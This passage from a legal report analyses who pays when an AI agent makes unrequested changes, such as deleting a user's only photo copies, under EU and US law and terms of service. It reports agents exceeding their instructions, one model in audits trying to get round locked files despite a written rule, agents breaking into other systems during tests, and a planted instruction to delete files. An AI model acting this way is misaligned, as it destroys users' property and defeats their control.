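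The directive added destroyed data to the list of damage users can claim for, with deleted files as the example. If deleting files could never be a safety failure, users could claim for lost data only when something else had gone wrong, such as a fire or a hack. It makes more sense to ask whether the product did its job badly or harmed something the user already had. An agent that leaves half of a user's pictures unsorted has done its job badly, which falls under EU contract rules on faulty digital services, but one that permanently deletes the only copies has harmed the user's data, which can reasonably count as unsafe.

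The test for a defect is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what an unusually trusting or wary user expects. A company's argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes is fair for a few misfiled pictures but weak for permanent deletion, because a company that knows its model makes mistakes can design the product so that users can undo them.

The user could point to a rival product that moves suspected duplicates to a recovery folder, or to a later update that adds such a folder, to show that a safer design was practical. Under Article 7, however, a better product or update does not by itself make a product defective.

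A warning such as "the assistant can make mistakes, so keep backups" would not make an unsafe agent safe, because under recital 31 a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The way a company presents its product can still count against it. If a company promises users the final say in its advertising, as Anthropic does, the public has reason to expect that its agent will not permanently delete anything without asking.

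Manufacturers must also allow for predictable carelessness. Recital 31 mentions machine users who lose concentration, and a user who approves the fortieth prompt without reading it behaves in much the same way. A design that is safe only if people read every prompt may therefore be defective, particularly since researchers have shown that people often approve an agent's overreach even when they do read the prompt.

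Under recital 32 of the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. EU lawmakers thus rejected, at least about compensation, Matthias's view that nobody can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. The recital concerns products that learn or acquire features after release, and the model inside an agent may stay fixed between updates. That should make little difference, because a fixed model's unpredictability is part of the design from the start. Companies still aren't liable for all unexpected behaviour, because the user must show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

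### Who has to pay

Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable. In the photo case, that is the product builder. A company that puts its own name on an agent built by someone else also counts as a manufacturer. The model developer is also liable if its model is a component whose defect made the whole product defective. Components can be intangible and include online services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so a model that the agent uses over the internet should qualify.

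This assumes the product builder integrated the model or consented to its integration. Some open platforms let users connect any model they like. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible or recommending certain brands. If the user chose the model, the builder remains liable for defects in its own framework, but a claimant has to bring any claim about the model against the model developer.

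The model developer has a defence under Article 11 if it can prove that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. In the photo case, the developer would argue that any model sometimes mistakes one picture for another, and that the builder chose to give this model a permanent delete tool. The defence would be stronger if tests showed the same model overreaching much more often in one product than in another, and weaker if there was evidence that the model kept overreaching despite a written rule against it.

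Article 11 does not specify what happens if the design and the model both contributed. But the developer bears the burden of proof, so it would probably lose if the court could not separate the two causes. "Instructions" here seems to mean what the builder told the developer to supply. The hidden prompts a builder writes for a model are better seen as part of the product's design, which gives the developer the same defence.

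When both companies are liable, the user can collect the whole €380 from either one without settling this argument, because Article 12 allows *joint and several liability*. The company that pays can then claim against the other under national law. Under the German bill, the split would depend on the circumstances, especially how far each company caused the damage. If the builder paid the user and a court put the model developer's share at a quarter, the builder could recover €95.

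As an exception, a builder has no recourse against a small software company if the builder waived that right in their contract. A small company is roughly one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The waiver doesn't affect the user's claim, and the exception doesn't cover large developers of AI models.

Companies outside the EU are liable too, but collecting money from them may be difficult. Article 8 therefore makes the importer liable as well, and any EU representative the manufacturer has appointed for tasks under EU law. An agent that a US company sells directly over the internet may have neither. If no liable company in the EU can be found, the user can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. This rule might apply to an app store as a distributor, or as an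 online platform if an average consumer would think the product came from the store or a trader under its control.

Some defences that help makers of ordinary goods are less useful to software companies. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the cause was software or an update within its control. The *development risk defence* protects a company that proves even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The user's complaint here is that the agent could delete pictures permanently without asking, which the builder could have discovered by looking at its own design, even if nobody could have predicted which 140 pictures the agent would confuse. The defence is not available in Finland, according to Reed Smith.

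A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a user who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. National courts will have to decide whether it is also negligent to keep the only copies of holiday pictures in a single folder. If a court put the user's share at a quarter, the user would receive €285. But it would be inconsistent to require manufacturers to design for inattentive users and then heavily penalise a user for ordinary inattention.

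An outsider's wrongdoing does not reduce the claim. If an attacker had planted an instruction to delete the pictures, and the agent was defective because it was vulnerable to such instructions, the builder would still owe the full amount. The builder also cannot limit its liability to the user by contract, so a term capping compensation at one month's subscription fee has no effect on a claim under the Directive.

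### Getting the evidence and using the presumptions

The user can prove the loss with the recovery firm's invoice and a list of the restored files, but most evidence about the defect is on the company's servers. Under Article 9, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. In the photo case, the original request, the agent's closing report and the list of missing files might be enough. The court could then order the company to produce the log, the model version and the framework's hidden instructions, with safeguards for trade secrets.

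A disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate. Courts can also require a company to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and recital 42 extends disclosure to documents the company has to compile for the purpose. Most users would find a readable timeline of what happened to the 140 pictures more useful than thousands of lines of raw log.

These rules apply only once the user has gone to court. The Directive leaves disclosure before proceedings and disclosure by third parties to national law. A user who sues only the product builder may therefore not obtain the model developer's records, which is a good reason to sue both. A company being sued can also seek evidence from the user, such as settings, earlier approvals and backups.

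Article 10 also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Prospects in the photo case |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Good, if the company withholds the log |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of damage | Defect | Poor, unless such a rule covers the agent |
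| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | Uncertain |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Good, once the user has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Reasonable |

Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. An agent that emptied the entire picture folder would come close to an obvious malfunction. An agent that removed thousands of true duplicates and 140 unique pictures looks more like a product with poor judgement, and the company could dispute that the agent malfunctioned.

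The presumption for excessive difficulty suits AI claims better. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the causal link hard to prove, but must still show that the defect or causal link is likely. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

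A breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, could in principle trigger the presumption about safety rules. The Directive's Recital 46 includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation, and the AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and is unlikely to include an agent that sorts pictures, orders ink or checks a calendar. The EU has also postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

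The AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A provider's breach of that duty would not help the user's claim in the photo case. The presumption applies only if the broken rule was intended to prevent the type of damage that occurred, and knowing that the assistant was an AI system would not have prevented the loss of the pictures.

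Even with these advantages, few people will go to court over €380. Article 5 allows someone to bring claims on behalf of several injured people where EU or national law permits it. This could work well for software, since thousands of customers may use the same version with the same defect. An organisation representing 1,000 users with identical losses would claim €380,000, enough to justify paying an expert to examine the logs.

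Users have three years to start proceedings from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. Someone who notices in 2029 that pictures disappeared in 2027 may therefore still have a claim.

### National laws in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their new laws into force. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. According to *Transposition Time*, by the law firm CMS, Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU.

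Germany has since completed its law. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed it on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but on 4 December the parliament's website still showed no government bill. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own email app, advises other small developers to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

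A user could lose the claim if their country implements the directive late, because consumers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read lost data into a statute that does not cover it. The user in the photo case might then be left with the unattractive option of seeking the €380 repair bill from the state for failing to pass the law on time.

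### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove claims based on fault rather than on defective products. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to establish that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

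The European Parliament debated reviving the proposal on 22 October 2026. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called its withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and asked why only the charger company should have to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Shortly before the debate, their colleague Brando Benifei had argued that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

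On the other side, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. According to Soares, she said her opponents were on a "different planet" for wanting more rules when Europe's developers already trailed their American and Chinese rivals. The commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the proposal but withdrew it because national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

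Van Sparrentak's comparison works less well for consumer products than it first appears, because the new Directive treats software makers much like charger makers. Kokalari's reply has a bigger flaw, since a fine doesn't compensate a user with a €380 bill. The case for new rules is more persuasive for the incidents that prompted the debate, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says that several members of parliament see gaps in the protection of both people and businesses. The Directive can't fill the gap for businesses because only people can claim under it, and a developer can defend itself by proving that it never put the system on the market or into service.

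Reviving the 2022 proposal would do less for people with small losses. It would have made fault easier to prove, but it left national law to decide which types of loss qualify for compensation. In a country where carelessness alone does not create a duty to compensate for pure economic loss, the user in the subscription case would still bear the $39.96 loss.

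## Claiming under US product liability and negligence law

The US has no federal counterpart to the EU directive. Product liability there is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case, and courts often consult the American Law Institute's summary of it, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A user who sues over an unrequested change has to show either that the agent is a defective product or that a company was careless. The user also has to show that the loss is a kind that tort law compensates, and most small claims fail this requirement, however bad the design was. If the user shows both, the court decides how to divide the fault.

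### Whether an agent is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Electricity and other intangible things can qualify if people distribute and use them enough like tangible property, but services never do. An agent that runs on a company's servers fits this definition poorly.

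Courts used to be reluctant to broaden product liability. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court added that software that fails to do its job might be one. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a 2020 appeal in which the judges declined to apply product liability to an algorithm, reasoning that such software supplies only "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations".

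A federal judge in Florida took a different approach in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued after her teenage son, who had become dependent on the chatbot characters in the Character.AI app, took his own life. The company argued that the app was a service. The judge held that it was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. An earlier Florida ruling had likewise treated Lyft's app as a product, in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone.

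*Garcia* is well known, but its authority is limited. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she assumed that the mother's allegations were true. A trial court's ruling also doesn't bind other courts. She later refused to let the defendants appeal early, as the National Law Review notes, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court will review the decision.

Similar suits have multiplied since. In February, the Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together at least nine California suits against OpenAI. Berbari and Laws see a wider shift, and quote an Illinois federal court's comment that whether software and AI are products "must be treated thoughtfully". But in October 2026 OpenAI was still telling a Florida court that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party'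 Crime*.

*Garcia* seems likely to be useful against purely functional agents, although Mukherjee and Chang suspect its use will be limited because such agents lack the human-like features at issue there. The older courts were worried about liability for ideas, and deleting a file doesn't express an idea. A user who complains that a delete tool had no recovery folder is complaining about its design. As under the EU directive, the user would have more trouble if the agent had only given advice.

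### What makes an agent defective

According to Tech Policy Press, product claims usually allege a manufacturing defect, a defective design or a failure to warn. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. This category fits software poorly because every customer runs the same version.

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Mukherjee and Chang relate this test to a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is due when

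*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that 1 photo clean-up in 500 destroys pictures that cost €380 to recover, and 1 calendar search in 500 leads to a €60 fee. Suppose also that users value their time at €15 an hour and take 7.9 seconds over each approval prompt, as in the consumer experiment.

| Safer design | Cost per task (*B*) | Expected loss without it (*P* × *L*) |
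|---|---|---|
| Keep deleted pictures for 30 days | €0.05 for storage | €0.76 |
| Ask about each of 40 groups of suspected duplicates | €1.32 of the user's time | €0.76 |
| Ask once before messaging the dentist | €0.03 of the user's time | €0.12 |

On these invented figures, a design is defective if it omits the recovery folder but not if it omits the 40 prompts. The case for the prompts would be even weaker if the table accounted for users who click yes anyway. A recovery folder can't undo a message sent to a dental practice, so the reasonable alternative in that case is for the agent to ask first, or to have read-only access when the user has asked it only to find a free hour.

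Courts in some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the California suits, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A jury could apply it to the photo case without an expert, since most people don't expect software that sorts pictures to destroy them. California accepts either test. If the claimant there shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which considerably helps a user who has never seen the company's files.

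To win a failure-to-warn claim, a user must show that the company should have disclosed a risk and that a warning would have made a difference. "The assistant can make mistakes" doesn't warn users that deletions are permanent. But a user who never reads warnings will struggle to show that a better one would have saved the pictures, and in Florida that can end the claim. Even a good warning doesn't excuse a bad design, because under the Restatement's commentary, manufacturers should design a risk out where they reasonably can.

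*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks it may become the main legal theory in cases about agents because it is flexible. The firm says a court might examine testing before release, monitoring, human oversight and the response to incidents. A company that received fifty complaints about lost pictures and left the delete tool unchanged would have difficulty showing that it took reasonable care. The user wouldn't have to prove that software is a product, since the claim concerns what the company did.

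The builder could not avoid liability by showing that rival agents also delete without asking, either. A well-known 1932 case involved tugboats that had no working radios, missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owners responsible even though radios were not yet standard on tugs, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Why lost money usually isn't enough

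Under the *economic loss rule*, a claimant generally can't use tort law to recover financial losses unless they result from an injury or from damage to property other than the product. In the leading case, *East River Steamship* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected a product liability claim over oil tanker turbines that had broken down and damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that buyers can protect themselves by contract, either paying more for a warranty or accepting less protection at a lower price. It also reasoned that tort liability for every lost dollar would have no clear limit. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states apply a similar rule.

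The losses in the subscription case ($39.96) and the calendar case (€60) are purely financial, so both tort claims fail in most states, even if the agent was badly designed. Pleading negligence instead of a product defect rarely helps.

The Supreme Court's reasoning fits a shipping company better than a consumer who asks a shopping agent to order ink, because consumers don't negotiate warranties with the agent's maker against unrequested membership sign-ups. This is a fair criticism of the rule, but courts apply it to consumers too, leaving them to rely on contract law and consumer protection statutes.

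States recognise exceptions to the economic loss rule, for instance for fraud. In 2013, Florida's supreme court confined the rule to product liability. An AI company that persuades a Florida court that its agent is a service may therefore avoid strict liability but lose the rule's protection. The user would still have to show that the company had a duty to protect customers from losing money, which is far from certain.

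### Whether deleted pictures are property

In the photo case, the user did lose something besides money. Under section 21 of the Restatement, a claimant can recover financial loss that follows from harm to their property, if that property is something "other than the defective product itself". The claim for €380 therefore depends on whether picture files are property for this purpose. Courts have not settled that question, and most of the closest decisions concern insurance.

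| Decision | What happened | How the court treated the data |
|---|---|---|
| *Ingram Micro* (federal court in Arizona, 2000) | A power cut wiped programming from a company's computers | The loss was "physical damage" under the insurance policy |
| *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (New York, 2007) | An insurer took back a computer holding an agent's emails and customer records | Electronic records can be the subject of *conversion*, the wrongful taking of property |
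| *AOL v. St. Paul* (federal appeals court, 2003) | Customers said that AOL's software had damaged their data and programs | Data was not "tangible property" under the insurance policy |
| *Ward General* (California, 2003) | A database crashed through an operator's mistake | The loss was not a "direct physical loss" under the insurance policy |
| *Transport Corp. v. IBM* (federal appeals court, 1994) | A disk drive failed and the data on it was lost | The data was part of the computer system, so the economic loss rule barred the tort claim |

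*AOL* has the most familiar facts, a consumer product that allegedly damaged its users' files. But the court was interpreting the word "tangible" in AOL's insurance policy, and section 21 doesn't contain that word. *Thyroff* helps the user more because it is a tort case, but it concerns conversion, which requires a deliberate act, and a mistaken deletion may not be one.

The *IBM* decision is the biggest obstacle because it applied the economic loss rule itself. But it applies less well here, because the buyer in that case kept the data on the disk, while the holiday pictures existed before the agent did and were in the user's own folder. That makes them other property in any ordinary sense, so the user has the stronger argument. The company would have a better case if the pictures were stored in its own cloud service, because it could then call them part of the product, as IBM did.

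Even a user who wins this point may have to argue about the amount of damages. Courts often refuse repair costs that exceed the market value of the damaged property, and these pictures have no market value. Many courts make an exception for belongings that have no market, such as family photographs, and award a sum based on their value to the owner. They tend to exclude sentimental value, so a claim is much safer if it is based on a recovery firm's invoice.

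### Dividing the fault

The company will probably argue that the user should have kept a backup or read the prompt. Most states reduce compensation by the user's share of the fault (*comparative fault*), but their rules differ when that share is large. The table applies these rules to a negligence claim for €380.

| State rule | User 25% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, as in California | €285 | €152 |
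| Modified comparative fault, as in most states | €285 | €0 |
| Contributory negligence, as in Virginia | €0 | €0 |

State law also determines whom the user can collect from. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the product builder and 25% each to the model developer and the user. In a state that holds each company liable only for its own share, the user has to collect €190 from the builder and €95 from the developer. If the developer is abroad or bankrupt, the user may not recover the €95. Under the EU directive, either company would be liable for the whole amount due.

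Section 5 of the Restatement limits the liability of companies that supply only a component. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration caused the defect. In *Garcia*, the mother also sued Google. The judge let that claim go ahead on allegations that Google had originally built the underlying model and supplied cloud computing without which the app could not have existed.

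Most model developers are less involved than that. One that sells the same model access to thousands of builders hasn't helped design a particular photo assistant, so a user would have to show that the model itself was defective. Test results could help show this. In Lim and Neo's audits, one model sometimes tried to get round locked files despite a written rule, which is hard to blame on whoever built the framework. A developer whose engineers helped the builder connect the delete tool has a weaker defense.

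A company may also argue that someone else's later act was a *superseding cause*, which would relieve the company of liability. Mukherjee and Chang point out that an act doesn't have this effect if it falls within the risk the company created. Clicking yes is a predictable response to a vague approval prompt, but a user who deliberately tricks the agent into ignoring its restrictions may bear most or all of the loss.

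### Tracing fault through an agent's design

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for deciding these questions, which they call *Operational Agency*. They worry that an agent's independence hides the human choices behind it. A user can point to a harmless request and a developer to a general-purpose tool. They would have courts examine three features of the agent, each as evidence about the people who made it:

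- what its makers built it to pursue, as evidence of intent
- what it could predict, as evidence of what its makers should have foreseen
- what safeguards it had, as evidence of whether they took care.

The court then draws a graph. People, companies and AI agents are the nodes, and arrows between them represent acts such as designing the agent or giving it an instruction. The court gives each arrow a weight, for example heavy, moderate or light, according to how much the act contributed to the harm. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent sends out other agents to copy protected material. If the developer rewarded speed above legality and ignored warnings in the agent's logs, its arrow is heavy. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent, but heavy if the user told the agent to bypass access restrictions.

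The photo case is a reasonable test of the method. Suppose the builder's documents show that it scored the agent on storage space freed and never counted wrongly deleted files. Suppose the log shows that the agent rated each of 460 pictures as 70% likely to be a duplicate and deleted them all. By the agent's own estimates, about 138 of them (30%) were originals, close to the 140 that were lost. Together with the missing recovery folder, this evidence would justify giving the builder a heavy weight. The user would get a light one, because the instruction was to "sort the holiday pictures". The likelihood scores are the most valuable evidence, because a conventional review of the design might have missed them.

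The method is less convincing when applied to other evidence of foresight. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer who trains a model on material describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of it. Large models train on much of the public internet, so this argument would make nearly every accident foreseeable. Relying on risk logs also favors builders that never record such scores, because they leave less evidence against themselves. To correct for this, courts would need to treat the failure to record them as a fault in itself.

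The weights also depend on judgement, so two experts could disagree about the same log. The more important limit for small claims is that the method deals only with fault. Mukherjee and Chang leave causation and damages to existing law, so even if a graph assigned all the blame for the subscription to the builder, the user would still lose under the economic loss rule. Applying the method would also take an expert, which makes little sense for €380.

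### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the photo case, neither the builder nor the model developer could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

The statute creates no new right to compensation. It doesn't make companies strictly liable, declare software to be a product or lift the economic loss rule, and the user still has to prove the rest of the claim. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. In practice, that argument can closely resemble the one the statute forbids, and judges will have to distinguish the two.

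The word "used" means the law can also apply against consumers. If the dental practice sued the patient over the moved appointment, the patient couldn't argue in defense that the agent had moved it autonomously. Frankfurt Kurnit expects other states to pass similar laws.

### Proposals in Congress

The most direct federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The Act would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section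 AI LEAD Act* adds that foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the US to receive legal papers, and that the Act would cover any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier.

The Act would end the dispute over section 19, but classifying an agent as a product wouldn't by itself make lost money count as property damage. The Act had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

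Most newer proposals address larger harms. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The CLAIM Act, a draft by the House Democrat Lori Trahan, is closer to the cases here because it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It may not cover the agent's own user, though, because it focuses on third parties.

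Another draft, a Senate bill from September, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If it overrode AB 316, California users could lose that law's protection. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would also impose a duty of care and override some state rules, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it may leave general state consumer law largely intact.

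Hawley argues for the AI LEAD Act by saying that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures a child, and that AI should be no different. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to deal with AI, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Ohm's two positions are compatible because judges can adapt old rules only if cases reach a decision, and *Garcia* settled.

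Opponents worry about slowing the industry down. At the same hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman says claimants' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry, but he also thinks early victories like *Garcia* may come to nothing. These fears carry more weight for suits over deaths than for suits over lost files, because a single award for a death can be enormous. In the invented figures above, paying every user who lost pictures would cost the builder €0.76 per clean-up, and it could avoid most of that by spending €0.05 on storage.

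### Taking the three cases to court

| | Photo case | Subscription case | Calendar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Recovery folder | Separate question about the membership | Read-only access |
| Type of loss | Arguably property damage | Lost money | Lost money |
| Tort claim | Uncertain, for up to €380 | Fails in most states | Fails in most states |

For losses this small, the choice of court may matter more than any of these doctrines. An individual can sue for up to $12,500 in California's small claims court. Filing a claim for a small loss costs $30, which the user can recover if they win, and neither side may bring a lawyer to the hearing. The judge wants a short account of what happened and what it cost. A company has to send an employee to respond to the claim, and many would rather refund the money.

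Small claims procedure has no pre-trial exchange of evidence, so the user can't make the company hand over its design documents before the hearing. Small claims court therefore suits a claim that the user can prove with the request, the agent's report and an invoice, but not a dispute about whether the model or the framework caused the deletion. The judge must still apply the law, so a user who lost only money should base the claim on contract or consumer protection law.

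A class action solves the cost problem by combining many claims. Together, 100,000 ink buyers' losses of $39.96 each would be enough to attract lawyers and pay for experts. If fees and costs took a third of a full recovery, each customer would receive $26.64. The court must find that the customers' claims have enough in common, which is plausible if the same checkout design signed them all up. Claims for lost pictures are harder to combine because users had different settings, backups and prompts, though a court might decide for everyone whether leaving out the recovery folder was a defect.

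The economic loss rule also applies to class actions, so a class of ink buyers would need a claim outside tort. Many users will have accepted terms of service that require private arbitration and bar class actions.

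## Using consumer protection law and challenging the terms of service

A company that receives a complaint about an unrequested change will probably point to its terms of service. These usually make the user responsible for what the agent does, limit what the company has to pay and determine where the user can sue. Consumer law overrides many of these terms in the EU and the UK, but fewer in the US. It is also the most promising route for the subscription and calendar cases, because a claim for breach of contract can cover lost money, which product liability and negligence claims usually don't.

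### What users agree to

OpenAI updated its rules for agents in November 2026. Its *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions its agents take "on your behalf" and for the resulting transactions. Users must also set suitable limits, review what the agent does, monitor their accounts and report payment errors to their bank. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to US users, make the user responsible for "all Actions". Users also accept that an action may not "operate as you intended", and that they should not rely on one without independently confirming its accuracy, which seems impossible with a permanent deletion.

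These clauses resemble those of other AI companies. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) compared the terms that six services offered EU consumers in November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. All six made users liable for the model's outputs, and none accepted any liability for those outputs or explained how users could control them. The study mostly concerned outputs such as text that infringes copyright, so it is only indirect evidence about deleted folders and unwanted purchases.

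US terms also cap what a company will pay. The table applies the caps to a user who has paid $20 a month for at least a year and to one who pays nothing. The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the Gemini figures from Google's general terms of May 2024, and the Copilot figures from Microsoft's services agreement of September 2025.

| Product | Cap for the paying user | Cap for the free user | Where disputes go |
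|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $240 (12 months' fees) | $100 | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
| Claude | $120 (six months' fees) | $100 | Courts in San Francisco |
| Gemini | $240 (12 months' fees) | $200 | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Copilot | $20 (one month's fee) | $10 | Arbitration |

The €380 loss in the photo case exceeds every cap. OpenAI also excludes damages for lost data. Anthropic excludes all direct and indirect damages before it sets its cap, which, read literally, leaves nothing for the cap to limit. The losses in the other two cases would fall under most of the caps, so the clauses about responsibility matter more there.

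A user can argue that those clauses don't cover unrequested changes. OpenAI's applies to actions taken on the user's behalf, and Anthropic defines "Actions" in a similar way. If the user asked only for ink, the agent arguably didn't accept the membership on the user's behalf. Courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. "Responsible" could also mean that the user answers to outsiders, such as the dental practice, without giving up claims against the company. Anthropic's US terms also require users to cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to their use of the service, whereas OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses.

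OpenAI's arbitration clause bars class actions but allows individual claims in small claims court. If one law firm files many similar arbitration claims, the arbitration body groups them into batches of up to 50, so claims from 100,000 ink buyers would need at least 2,000 batches. Anthropic's US terms have no arbitration clause or class action ban. A user in Maine won't travel to San Francisco to sue over $39.96, but a lawyer representing thousands of users might file there.

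US courts usually enforce class action bans in consumer contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. California's courts had refused to enforce the bans in contracts like theirs, because hardly anyone would sue alone over such a small amount. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the California rule.

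### What product builders agree to

A product builder that uses another company's model signs a separate contract with that company. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the builder must judge whether the model's outputs suit its product and where a person should review them. Anthropic promises to defend the builder against claims that the model infringes intellectual property, but not against claims over deleted files. It excludes damages for lost data and caps other damages at the fees the builder paid in the previous 12 months.

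OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement puts more of the risk on the builder. The builder is responsible for what its users do, and must cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider brings a claim related to the builder's application. The agreement also has a 12-month cap, but it doesn't apply to these costs.

Suppose 1,000 users of a photo assistant each lose €380, the builder compensates them all, and a court puts the model developer's share at a quarter. The builder could normally recover €95,000 from the developer. If the builder had paid €6,000 for the model in the past year, a cap set at 12 months' fees would reduce that to €6,000, and the exclusion for lost data might reduce it to nothing. If the users sued the developer first, a promise like the one in OpenAI's agreement could require the builder to pay the whole €380,000.

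Developers can reasonably defend these terms because they don't choose the tools that a builder adds. But the terms also apply when the fault lies in the model itself, and a small builder can't negotiate them or easily absorb the loss.

The user isn't a party to this contract between businesses. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes Frankfurt Kurnit's view that such arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators". These arrangements matter to users mainly when the builder runs out of money.

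### Faulty digital services in the EU

When an app or online service is faulty, the EU's Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770) gives consumers a claim against the company they contracted with, which for an AI agent is normally the product builder. The directive covers agents that people pay for and most that they get in exchange for personal data.

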